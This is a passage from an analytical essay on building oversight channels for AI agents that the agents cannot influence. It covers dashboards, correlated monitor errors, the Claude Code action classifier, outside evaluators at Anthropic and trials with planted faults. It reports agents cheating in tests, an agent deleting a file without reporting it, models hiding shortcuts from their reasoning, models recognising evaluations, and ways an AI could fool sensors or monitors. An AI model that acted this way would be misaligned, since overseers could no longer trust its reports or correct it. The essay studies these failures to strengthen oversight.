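All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports on newer models, which the security company Gray Swan tested in 25 scenarios that tempt agents to cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The tests measure cheating rather than candour, but the models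 differ so much that the 2025 rates are a poor guide to any particular system in use now.

### What would show deliberate concealment

The most direct evidence would be written reasoning in which a model considers what its overseer can see and then leaves something out. OpenAI has published examples of reasoning in which a model weighs what a reviewer could find out, but in one of them the model then decided to follow its instructions, so such reasoning alone doesn't prove concealment.

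The absence of such reasoning isn't reassuring either if training has penalised it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes accidents like Google's at Anthropic. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the model's written reasoning.) It warns that misleading reasoning may lead people who see a model misbehave to conclude wrongly that the misbehaviour was unintentional. It also notes that Anthropic did not rely much on reading models' reasoning for the claims in its risk report, so the accidents weakened those claims less than they might have.

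Overseers can also look inside a model, but a method that detects misleading output that arose in one way may miss it when it arose in another. Wen and colleagues tested software that examines a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, scoring 99.3% where guessing gives 50%. On the models that Wen and colleagues had trained for approval, it did little better than guessing. The criticisms of their training apply to this result too, but it is still a reason not to treat a clean result from a deception detector as proof that a system's reports are fair.

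### A system that controls the cameras

An earlier thought experiment, from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), shows how selection and concealment could become hard to separate in a system that plans ahead. In it, an AI system runs a building called the SmartVault to protect a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't follow the complicated actions the system takes to keep it safe.

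The system considers many possible sequences of actions and predicts what the camera will show after each. People have rated examples of such footage, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted footage would get the best rating. Stopping a thief produces good footage, but so does letting the thief swap the diamond for a fake, or putting a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. If a trick like this is easier than stopping the thief, the system may well choose it.

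The search ranks plans only by how their results will look, so it can pick a misleading plan without any intent to deceive. But to predict the footage correctly, the system has to represent somewhere that the camera no longer shows the real room, which is information the owner lacks and would want. An agent that does a job and also builds the dashboard for it is in a comparable position, since it can make the dashboard look better by doing better work or by changing what the dashboard displays.

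Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to add independent sensors, such as more cameras, but they aren't satisfied with relying on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all. They also think it is dangerous if the owner needs ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. They would rather train the system to answer truthfully when the owner asks whether the diamond is still there.

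This is difficult because people can supply correct answers only for cases they understand. A system could answer all of those correctly and still give false answers about tampering that nobody can detect. The thought experiment looks for the worst case, so it doesn't indicate how likely this is. Its practical lesson is that asking an agent about its own work is a useful check only if the overseer has some other reason to believe the answer.

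### The case for poor design

The claim that AI systems' displays favour those systems is an inference from related behaviour, because none of these studies had a model design the display people used to judge it. The models in Wen and colleagues' experiment wrote arguments for their answers, and Guo and colleagues' agents wrote final reports, but neither built a dashboard or chose an alert threshold. Li and Yin fitted explanations to their readers, but researchers chose the objective and the explanations concerned a different system's advice.

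A sceptic can attribute most of that behaviour to poor design rather than a bias towards the system. People were building misleading displays long before AI systems helped them. No one at the Milford Haven refinery, for example, wanted operators to miss the fault behind the alarms. Mitchell and colleagues take the approval loop seriously, but they also describe current tools for overseeing agents as poorly designed. They say these tools show the system's processing in the system's own terms, and tell users to check the output without giving them a practical way to do so.

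If the sceptical view is right and poor design is the whole explanation, displays should make systems look worse than they are about as often as they make them look better, and a good template should remove most of the problem. Guo and colleagues' finding about strict formats fits the second prediction. Nobody seems to have tested the first, which would require counting errors in both directions.

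Mitchell and colleagues reply that better tools are necessary but not enough, because explanations can increase unwarranted trust and no interface can cure the fatigue of a long session. That is a fair point about overseers, but it doesn't show that systems produce flattering displays. Google's training run is better evidence of that. The model mentioned shortcuts less when mentioning them was penalised, while mentions held steady in a comparable run without the penalty. A badly designed template can't explain this difference.

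Poor design and inherited habits probably account for most of what people have seen so far. Google's accident shows that selection can also happen, but not how much it affects products in ordinary use. There is even less evidence of deliberate concealment in everyday reports. The sceptical view is less reassuring about the future, because agents' summaries could become more misleading with each new version if a company keeps training on approvals, whereas a badly designed summary template doesn't get worse over time.

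## What makes an oversight channel independent of the system it watches

An overseer needs an independent channel to check an agent's account of its own work. A channel is independent if the agent can't alter its data, which data reach the overseer, or how they are presented. Few real channels fully meet this definition, so it helps to examine the three parts separately.

### Five questions about one dashboard

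Suppose the engineer's company builds a dashboard for the agent that fixed the sales report.

| Question | Answer for this dashboard | Independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the data? | The database server logs every change to its access settings, and the agent can't edit the log | Yes |
| Who selects from it? | Fixed rules from the security team pick out changes that affect customer data | Yes |
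| Who presents it? | The agent writes a one-line description of each change | No |
| Who can change the tools? | Another copy of the agent maintains the dashboard's code, and an engineer approves its edits | Partly |
| Who gains from a good result? | The team that runs the agent also reports its safety record to management | No |

At 2:14 a.m. the server logs the access change and the rules select it, so it reaches the dashboard whatever the agent does. But the agent wrote the description the engineer reads, "Permissions updated to complete task", so the dashboard is independent of the agent only in its data. The company could easily fix this by printing the server's own entry, "read access: all staff", beside the agent's sentence.

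Another dashboard could have the opposite weakness if an outside firm designs it and writes every description, but works from a list of actions that the agent submits after each job. If the agent leaves the access change off the list, the firm cannot restore it. This is the worse of the two failures, because an engineer who distrusts a description can at least open the log.

A dashboard that is independent today may not be next month if the overseen system, or a copy of it, can edit the selection rules. The engineer's approval of those edits protects the dashboard only as far as the engineer understands them. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI companies track the permissions their AI systems hold, and count this among the easiest measures to start with. They expect reviewing past work to see how well oversight caught errors to take the most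 effort.

The question of who gains mostly concerns people. A team that looks good when there are few incidents has a reason to leave a vague template alone, even if the agent had no part in writing it. The opposite bias is also possible, since a firm that sells monitoring tools does better when its customers are worried.

### A light wired to the command

On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the electrical command to open the valve stopped, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving that command.

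Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Another instrument seemed to show that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The operators missed other clues. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but they put this down to a leak they already knew about. The gauge for the tank that collected the escaping water was on the back of the control panels, where they couldn't see it. The leak stopped only after a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing a second valve.

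The light worked as designed, and nobody gained from the mistake. The problem was that it took its data from the control circuit instead of the valve. US regulators later required plants to show the position of such valves directly.

A dashboard for an AI agent can have the same gap. Suppose the engineer presses "Restore old settings" and the row turns green as soon as the agent sends the command. If the database rejects the command, the row is still green and all staff can still read the customer records. A query run by something other than the agent could check the database to see who has access now. This takes little effort and would also catch cases where the agent never sent the command.

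### Cars that passed the official test

Accurate instruments can also mislead if they are used only in conditions that the system can recognise. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official laboratory test and fully ran the emission controls only during it. The cars passed even though the laboratory's equipment was sound.

In 2013, West Virginia University engineers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, fitted portable analysers to two diesel Volkswagens and a diesel BMW and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed at or below the limit, which made it hard to blame the equipment or the roads. Volkswagen first offered technical explanations and recalled cars for a software update, but regulators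 retested them and still found high emissions. In September 2015, after US regulators had withheld approval of its next diesel models, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to lower emissions during official tests, and said that about 11 million cars worldwide were affected.

Even a laboratory with no ties to Volkswagen would have got the same passing result from the same procedure. The road measurements worked because they sampled the exhaust during normal driving and the people who made them had no stake in the cars passing.

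AI models sometimes recognise tests too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of that summer, lists among its limitations that awareness of being evaluated "may be more prevalent than we believe". The nearest equivalent to a road test for an AI system is to compare its behaviour in evaluations with the raw record of its ordinary work.

### Separating protection from control

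A nuclear plant has a control system, which keeps temperature and pressure in their normal range, and a protection system, which shuts the reactor down if either leaves that range. Suppose both systems rely on the same temperature sensor, and it reads too low. The control system adds heat, and the protection system does nothing because it gets the same low reading. A single fault has both started the accident and disabled the safeguard against it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

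In US nuclear regulations, General Design Criterion 24 governs what a plant's protection system can share with its control system. If a shared part fails or is out of service, what remains must still meet every requirement for a protection system. The criterion allows some connections between the two systems but limits them so that they don't significantly impair safety. For example, a plant can pass a reading from the protection system to the control system through an isolation device, which stops an electrical fault on the control side from travelling back.

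IEC 61511, a comparable standard for process industries such as oil refining and chemicals, treats the system that runs the plant and the system that makes it safe as separate layers. When engineers add up the layers that protect against an accident, they can't count one that depends on the part whose failure would cause the accident. For example, if a stuck level gauge could make a tank overflow, an alarm that uses the same gauge doesn't count as protection against the overflow.

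Under a rule like this, the sales report agent's monitor would read the database server's log instead of the agent's and run under an account the agent can't use. Someone outside the agent's team would approve changes to the monitor.

The analogy is limited because AI agents can learn, unlike valves and gauges. If the company trains its agents to get lower scores from the monitor, they can adapt to it without sharing any hardware, code or login with it. In the run where Google accidentally penalised a model's reasoning, the training signal was enough to change what the model mentioned. Separation for AI systems therefore has to cover any monitor output that reaches training, as well as the connections between running programs.

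### Separate monitors with the same blind spots

Suppose a company has two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions, and an alert from either one reaches the overseer. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the first monitor misses 100. What the second adds depends on c, its chance of missing an action that the first has already missed. The share that both miss is

0.1 × c

| Relation between the monitors | c | Caught only by the second monitor | Missed by both |
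|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10% | 90 | 10 (1%) |
| Partly shared errors | 40% | 60 | 40 (4%) |
| Identical errors | 100% | 0 | 100 (10%) |

Testing the monitors one at a time gives the same results in all three rows, so the company has to test both on the same harmful actions and count how often they fail together. The joint failure rate can also be below 1% if each monitor is strong where the other is weak, so two different mediocre monitors may be better than two copies of a good one.

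Software engineers once hoped that separate teams would make independent errors. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment.

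The researchers then ran every program on a million further cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as independent errors would produce, and as many as eight failed in some cases. The programmers hadn't copied one another, but they often made different mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem, such as awkward points of geometry, so their programs failed on the same inputs.

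A second version can still be worth having, but the result is a reason not to multiply failure rates as though versions written separately must fail independently. A company does this calculation when it says that two monitors that each miss 10% of problems will both miss only 1%.

Language models have more in common than those students did, since they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers.

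*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made errors similar to their own. So buying the monitor from another company helps, but probably less than it used to. These studies mostly used exam-style questions, and the 60% isn't a value for c, because it leaves out how often both models are wrong. A company would have to measure c on its own agents' actions.

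A model that judges its own work has the most obvious conflict of interest, although favoring its own answers isn't always an error. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined this preference using mathematics, factual knowledge and programming tasks with checkable answers. Much of strong models' preference for their own answers was justified because those answers were better. But when a model's own answer was wrong, stronger models were more biased toward it, and those are the cases where an overseer most needs the reviewer.

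How an action is presented to the reviewer also matters. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had models judge the risk or correctness of coding and computer-use actions. The models were more lenient when an action appeared earlier in the conversation as their own than when the same action appeared in a new conversation as someone else's. Telling a model that it had written the action did not have this effect by itself. A company that must use the same model as agent and reviewer should at least start the review in a new session. It should also test the reviewer on actions from its own sessions, because tests on prepared examples can make it look stricter than it is.

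### The automated check in Claude Code

The classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions in auto mode is partly independent of the agent it watches. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, because software first strips out everything the agent has written to the user and the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already given implicit approval. Removing the tool results keeps out hostile instructions from files and web pages.

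Anthropic also tried giving the classifier different inputs. When it also received the agent's messages and the tools' results, it did worse on a set of cases in which agents had overstepped. When it received only the commands, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest of these cases but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Withholding information prevents the classifier from checking some actions. If a command would cancel a job the user never named, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation. It also leaves the agent's reasoning to a different kind of monitor, arguing that a model may hide its intentions in its reasoning but reveal them through its actions, or the reverse. This is a sensible way to look for monitors that miss different things.

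The design is weaker when an agent hands part of a job to a subagent, because the agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message in the subagent's session, and everything the subagent does then appears authorised. The overseen system would be writing the text that the check treats as the user's. To address this, Anthropic runs the classifier when the main agent delegates the task, while the instruction is still recognisable as the agent's own choice. The classifier runs again on the subagent's whole history before the results go back, but a bad verdict at that stage only adds a warning.

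Fixed rules decide which actions the classifier reviews. It doesn't review file reads or edits inside the project, partly because the user can inspect edits later through version control, which records changes to code. It does review commands that reach outside the project, which would include the sales report agent's change to the database settings. The default rules also block actions that disable logging or alter the agent's own permissions, which protects the oversight tools from the system they monitor.

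The check has two stages. A fast filter flags anything doubtful, and a slower stage then reviews the same input using written reasoning. The action goes ahead if either stage allows it, so the second stage can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first one missed. In this respect, the stages differ from the two monitors in the calculation above. Adding the second stage cut false alarms sharply but raised misses on the real cases from about 7% to 17%.

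Anthropic makes both the agent and the classifier that checks it, and when it described the design, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as the agent. Hiding the agent's prose stops one model from persuading the other, but it doesn't prevent mistakes that both would make independently. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user said as consent. Agents that overstep have often misread the user's wishes in the same way, so this looks like a shared error, though Anthropic's figures don't separate shared errors from ordinary ones. A check that doesn't use a language model, such as requiring a named person to approve every change to customer data, would not depend on how a model interprets consent.

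### A model that helped debug its own evaluation

Companies decide whether a model is safe to release partly by running evaluations, and somebody can change the software that runs them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's test results, says that Anthropic used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluation, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The card says that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer didn't intend, could influence the tools meant to measure it. It also warns that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

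Anthropic judged the risk insignificant in this case for two reasons. It considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous and coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, since some of the evidence came from an evaluation process that the model had worked on. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic acknowledges the circularity without resolving it, but credits the company with being more open than its competitors.

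The oversight isn't entirely circular, because the card also reports tests by outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and a separate team inside Anthropic critiques the reports on dangerous capabilities. Nothing in the card suggests that the model tampered with anything.

An ordinary mistake is more likely than sabotage, and it could still favour the model. If a bug in the test software makes a model look more dangerous than it is, the team will probably investigate, because the result is alarming and delays the release. A bug that makes the model look safer gives nobody a reason to investigate. If engineers and their AI assistants fix mostly the first kind, the remaining bugs will tend to make the model look safer, even though nobody intended it. A team could counter this by having people who don't know the results choose which parts of the test software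 to check.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A favourable review of this kind should add almost nothing to a reader's confidence, because no reviewer is less independent than the model whose safety is being assessed. The model may well find real gaps in the safety argument, though.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

A company that builds an AI system, monitors it and reports on it gains from a good result at every step. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to this conflict of interest by promising "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded outside evaluators, who would check safety practices and report incidents. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work. It also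 named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Its criteria for independence include a rule that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

METR had already assessed Anthropic's models on more restrictive terms. Its summary of a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR added a few tests of its own over ten working days. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version.

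The review METR published in October is more critical. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

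Jurkovic and colleagues depended on Anthropic's internal report for all their data. If anything, that makes their verdict on the monitoring more persuasive, because Anthropic had no reason to make its own monitoring look bad. The company could also have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Outsiders still can't see the examples, so they have to trust METR's reading of them.

By November, METR had much fuller access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. But this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk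 Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

| METR's work in 2026 | Main source of data | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, test of Mythos 5.1 | Information from Anthropic, plus a few tests by METR | Could edit METR's draft, subject to METR's approval |
| October, review of misalignment risk | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
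| November, assessment of AI research | Private risk report and other internal data | Could redact, and removed most of the key evidence |

Evaluators who get more access to a company's data evidently don't also get more freedom to present it, because the company may want to keep more of what they see from being published.

The private data did expose a difference in presentation. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the report, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".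 Both descriptions are accurate, but the public would have had only the more comfortable one without a reader who had seen both versions.

The terms for the embedded team are better on paper. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that Anthropic has given up its veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

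SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR takes no payment from these companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

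Some of this is speculative, especially the essay's suspicions about where METR's grants come from, and METR's October review is not the work of a captured evaluator. It also appeared before Anthropic published the terms that rule out a veto. But the point about ending the arrangement still holds. Anthropic and Amodei both compare the scheme to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. An evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill could lose that access by writing a harsh report.

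Employee-like access can also leave evaluators dependent on tools built by the system they are evaluating. The METR team uses Anthropic's laptops and internal tools, and Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. If the evaluators learn about Claude's conduct from internal dashboards that Claude helped build, then what data to collect, what to show and much of how to show it have been decided before their independent work begins. They would be much more independent if they could search the raw records with their own software than they are with employee-like access alone.

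Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could partly resolve the conflict over publication by setting up confidential reporting of measures such as how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, and publishing only industry-wide totals. Officials would see figures that a company would not publish itself, although the company would still produce them.

### What the EU's AI Act leaves to the provider

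Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the most prominent legal requirement for human oversight, obliges providers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The provider either builds oversight measures into the system or specifies measures that the organisation using it should take.

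The company that sells an AI system usually also decides what the log contains, which events raise an alert and how the screen describes them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require any of the overseer's information to come from a source outside the system. For most of the high-risk uses that the act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, providers may assess their own compliance. A provider could therefore satisfy the article with an honest, well-made interface and no independent channel.

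These rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. An agent that repairs sales reports would not normally count as high-risk, while one that ranks job applicants would.

The act requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent people and, where they control the system's automatic logs, to keep them for at least six months. An employer with a hiring system could use the logs to build a second display of its own, although the provider would still have decided what the system records.

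## How far AI should design these displays, and how to test them

An employer that builds its own display from a hiring system's logs will probably ask an AI system to write the code, so excluding the provider still leaves open how much of the design AI should do. Three positions have serious arguments behind them: the overseen system should take no part in designing its oversight interface, it may propose designs that others approve and test, or automated review should replace most human review.

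### Keeping the overseen system out

An AI system can't slant a display it had no part in building, so excluding it works whether the slant would come from habit, training on approvals or deliberate concealment. Exclusion also protects against distortions too rare for any test to find. Ghanem (2026) adds in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that models tend not to recognise the kinds of mistake they often make. For example, an agent that opens a database to all staff because this looks like normal practice would probably also leave such changes off a list of alerts.

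The main objection to building these displays without AI is that an engineer working alone can read only a small part of what the agents produce, so an access change in the rest would probably go unread. Mitchell and colleagues note that the record mixes reasoning, plans, tool settings and messages between components, some of which change or disappear as the agent works. Displays built entirely by hand also cover only the actions their designers expected. When agents start using a new service, its events appear only in the log until somebody writes a rule to display them.

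Defenders can reply that they want to exclude only the overseen system. Another developer's model could build the display, although different models increasingly make similar mistakes. For the most serious events, a company may not need a model at all. A few lines of fixed code can, for example, report every change in who can read customer data. Exclusion therefore takes little effort for events that a company can name in advance, but much more for other events.

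### Letting it propose designs

An AI system can read every log, spot new kinds of event and draft dozens of layouts in an afternoon. If a trial then shows that overseers catch more faults with one of those layouts, it matters less whether an AI or a person designed it. Ghanem takes this view of security requirements, writing that a "machine may draft, not decide".

The objection is that people approve designs with the same limited attention they give to approving commands, and they can choose only from the designs the AI offers. If all ten proposed dashboards put access changes under "configuration changes", picking the best one won't make those changes visible.

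However, a company approves a layout a few times a year but approves commands thousands of times a day, so it can spend a week testing each layout. It can also have someone other than the designer write the list of events that every proposal must show. This reply holds only to the extent that the tests catch bad layouts.

### Replacing most human review

The best evidence for automated review is Anthropic's trial, in which software stopped far more of the planted commands than people did. Anthropic says auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested. Ghanem cites the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, where automated systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws with no human help. Some decisions, such as slowing a burst of fraudulent logins, must be made too quickly for a person to review them first.

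But somebody has to oversee the automated reviewer, and the display of its verdicts then becomes the oversight interface. If the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the agent, that display won't flag them. People who stop reviewing also lose practice. Mitchell and colleagues recall the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over.

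A system's accuracy doesn't show how much human review it still needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's for each to reach 76% reliability. The paper also cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation, so replacing most human review would be a large change.

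Supporters of automation can answer that people should stop approving individual actions and do work that suits them better. In Ghanem's scheme, an accountable person defines a set of reversible actions that the machine may take alone, and people audit a sample of them afterwards. Ghanem predicts that at high volume these audits catch more than approving every action would, but presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly.

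A company can combine the three positions. It could exclude the overseen system from decisions about logging, thresholds and which events must appear, accept its proposals for layout and grouping, and automate the review of actions that are easy to undo. The overseen system should also have no role in designing the display of the automated reviewer's verdicts, because there is no further check after that display.

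### What overseers wanted from an interface

Little research has asked overseers what would help them. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran four workshops with 12 people who had grading experience, half in computer science and half in psychology, for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). An AI system had graded 41 answers to each of two exercises, and participants had 20 minutes to check its work, or about 15 seconds per answer.

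Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the results, but later called this inefficient. They then designed paper prototypes that directed them to a subset, such as unusual answers, grades the AI was unsure of, or students just below the pass mark. Two of the four groups left out "accept" and "reject" buttons for each test and kept one button to finish the task, because deciding on every test drew them back into grading. The researchers derived twelve design considerations from the workshops and a theory of what makes work satisfying, such as making the overseer's role clear and showing what their corrections changed.

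Nobody tested whether the prototypes helped people find errors. Leaving out the button would also not suit every kind of oversight. Without it, a student's test keeps the AI's grade if nobody opens it. That is tolerable when a teacher can correct the grade later, but on a screen for approving access to a customer database, it would work like a preselected "Approve".

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor reviewed at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, held workshops after 6 and 12 weeks, and gave out four questionnaires. At the first workshop, tutors called the work repetitive and doubted that their feedback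 had any effect. In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes.

| Change | What tutors made of it |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing which conversations to review | Among the most valued, and made the work less monotonous |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Created a sense of community |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Welcome, but too infrequent |
| Option to save a conversation for later | Little needed, though one tutor used it to bring cases to colleagues |
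| Messages to students | Allowed more direct corrections, but students couldn't reply |
| One revision of the assistant's instructions, based on tutors' feedback | Gave the work a clearer purpose, but tutors wanted continuing updates |

Tutors still couldn't tell whether most of their feedback mattered. The revised instructions addressed this best, by changing the assistant rather than the screen. Tutors also lacked a shared standard. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can reveal such disagreements, but somebody has to decide what the assistant should do.

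The same applies to agents. If a company's overseers are evenly split on whether opening a database to one extra team is acceptable, no dashboard will make their decisions consistent. The study also had only eight participants, who used the new interface for about three weeks, and it measured how they experienced the work rather than how many errors they caught.

### Planted faults

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that tests under the EU's AI Act will range from checklists to trials in which overseers watch a system and try to catch its errors. Testing whether people notice when to press a dashboard's stop button requires a trial, because a checklist can confirm only that the button exists.

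Airports have long run trials of this kind during ordinary work. Software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the security officer spots it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the inserted images also give officers practice and feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. Under EU rules, many airports give extra training to officers whose detection rate is too low, and these officers must pass a test before they return to screening.

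At the airport in the study, officers caught 88% of the planted items. But when 51 officers rated 600 of the images, they judged about 34% unrealistic, including 65% of those with loose items in a tray and 8% of those with a bag. Some objects seemed to pass through other things, such as the heel of a shoe, and some lay where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the detection rate probably overstates how well officers would find real threats. The rate can still be useful for comparisons, because officers who do better on planted images also do better on a certification test.

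An engineer could learn to recognise planted faults if they always arrive on the hour, come from an unfamiliar account or lack the commands that normally surround such a change. A better planted fault copies a real incident, including the surrounding log entries, but alters only the dashboard's data so that no customer records are exposed. The company should hide the planted faults from the agent and its copies, and replace the faults regularly. Otherwise, a system could design a display that handles those faults well and others badly.

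The faults should also be hard to see, because a test made up only of crashes and error messages would make any dashboard look better than it is. *Looks Fine to Me* compared visible failures with silent defects, in which an agent's program seems to work but is wrong. Participants often ran general checks that produced no evidence about the silent defects.

Planting faults to test overseers also changes how well they detect faults. In the visual search experiments described earlier, people missed far fewer targets when targets were common. If one item in ten is a planted fault, overseers will probably catch a larger share of faults than they would with one real fault in two thousand. Airports count this as a benefit, but a detection rate measured with so many planted faults won't last after the planting stops.

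### Trials of rival displays

When a company compares two displays, it should count the faults that overseers find with each. Approvals are a poor measure because a display that hides faults will get more of them, and satisfaction is little better. Even overall accuracy can mislead, as the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues shows. Accuracy was 73% with the standard display and 77% with the new one, but the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. The whole gain came from two correct answers that they wrongly rejected with the standard display.

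Speed is worth measuring, but it also can't replace a test of whether overseers notice a problem. *AgentGUI* (2026) compared a new interface with a dashboard that contained the same kinds of information. Its eight participants answered questions about what an agent had done. With the new interface, they were about a minute faster on questions about how the agent spent its time or which files it produced. Those questions told participants what to look for, but an overseer has to notice the access change without a prompt.

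Trials this small can't rule out serious harm. Suppose that overseers catch 60% of faults with the current display, and the company wants to know if a new one would cut this to 45%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting such a fall (the trial's power), with a 5% risk of a false finding when the displays are equally good. If p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and p̄ is their average, the number of planted faults for each display is

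n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall in the rate from 0.60 to 0.45, n is about 173 faults per display, or 346 in total. With only 24 faults per display, the chance of detecting that fall is about 18%. Twenty overseers who each met two planted faults a day could complete the full trial in nine working days.

The formula treats every catch as independent, but some overseers are better than others. Every overseer should therefore use both displays, in random order and with different faults to catch on each. The company should also count needless interventions, because otherwise a display that led people to reject everything would score best.

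Testing many proposals also inflates the best score. If ten equally good displays are each tested on 173 faults, the highest score will on average be nearly six percentage points too high by luck alone, so the winning display needs a second trial with new faults.

### Random checks against the raw record

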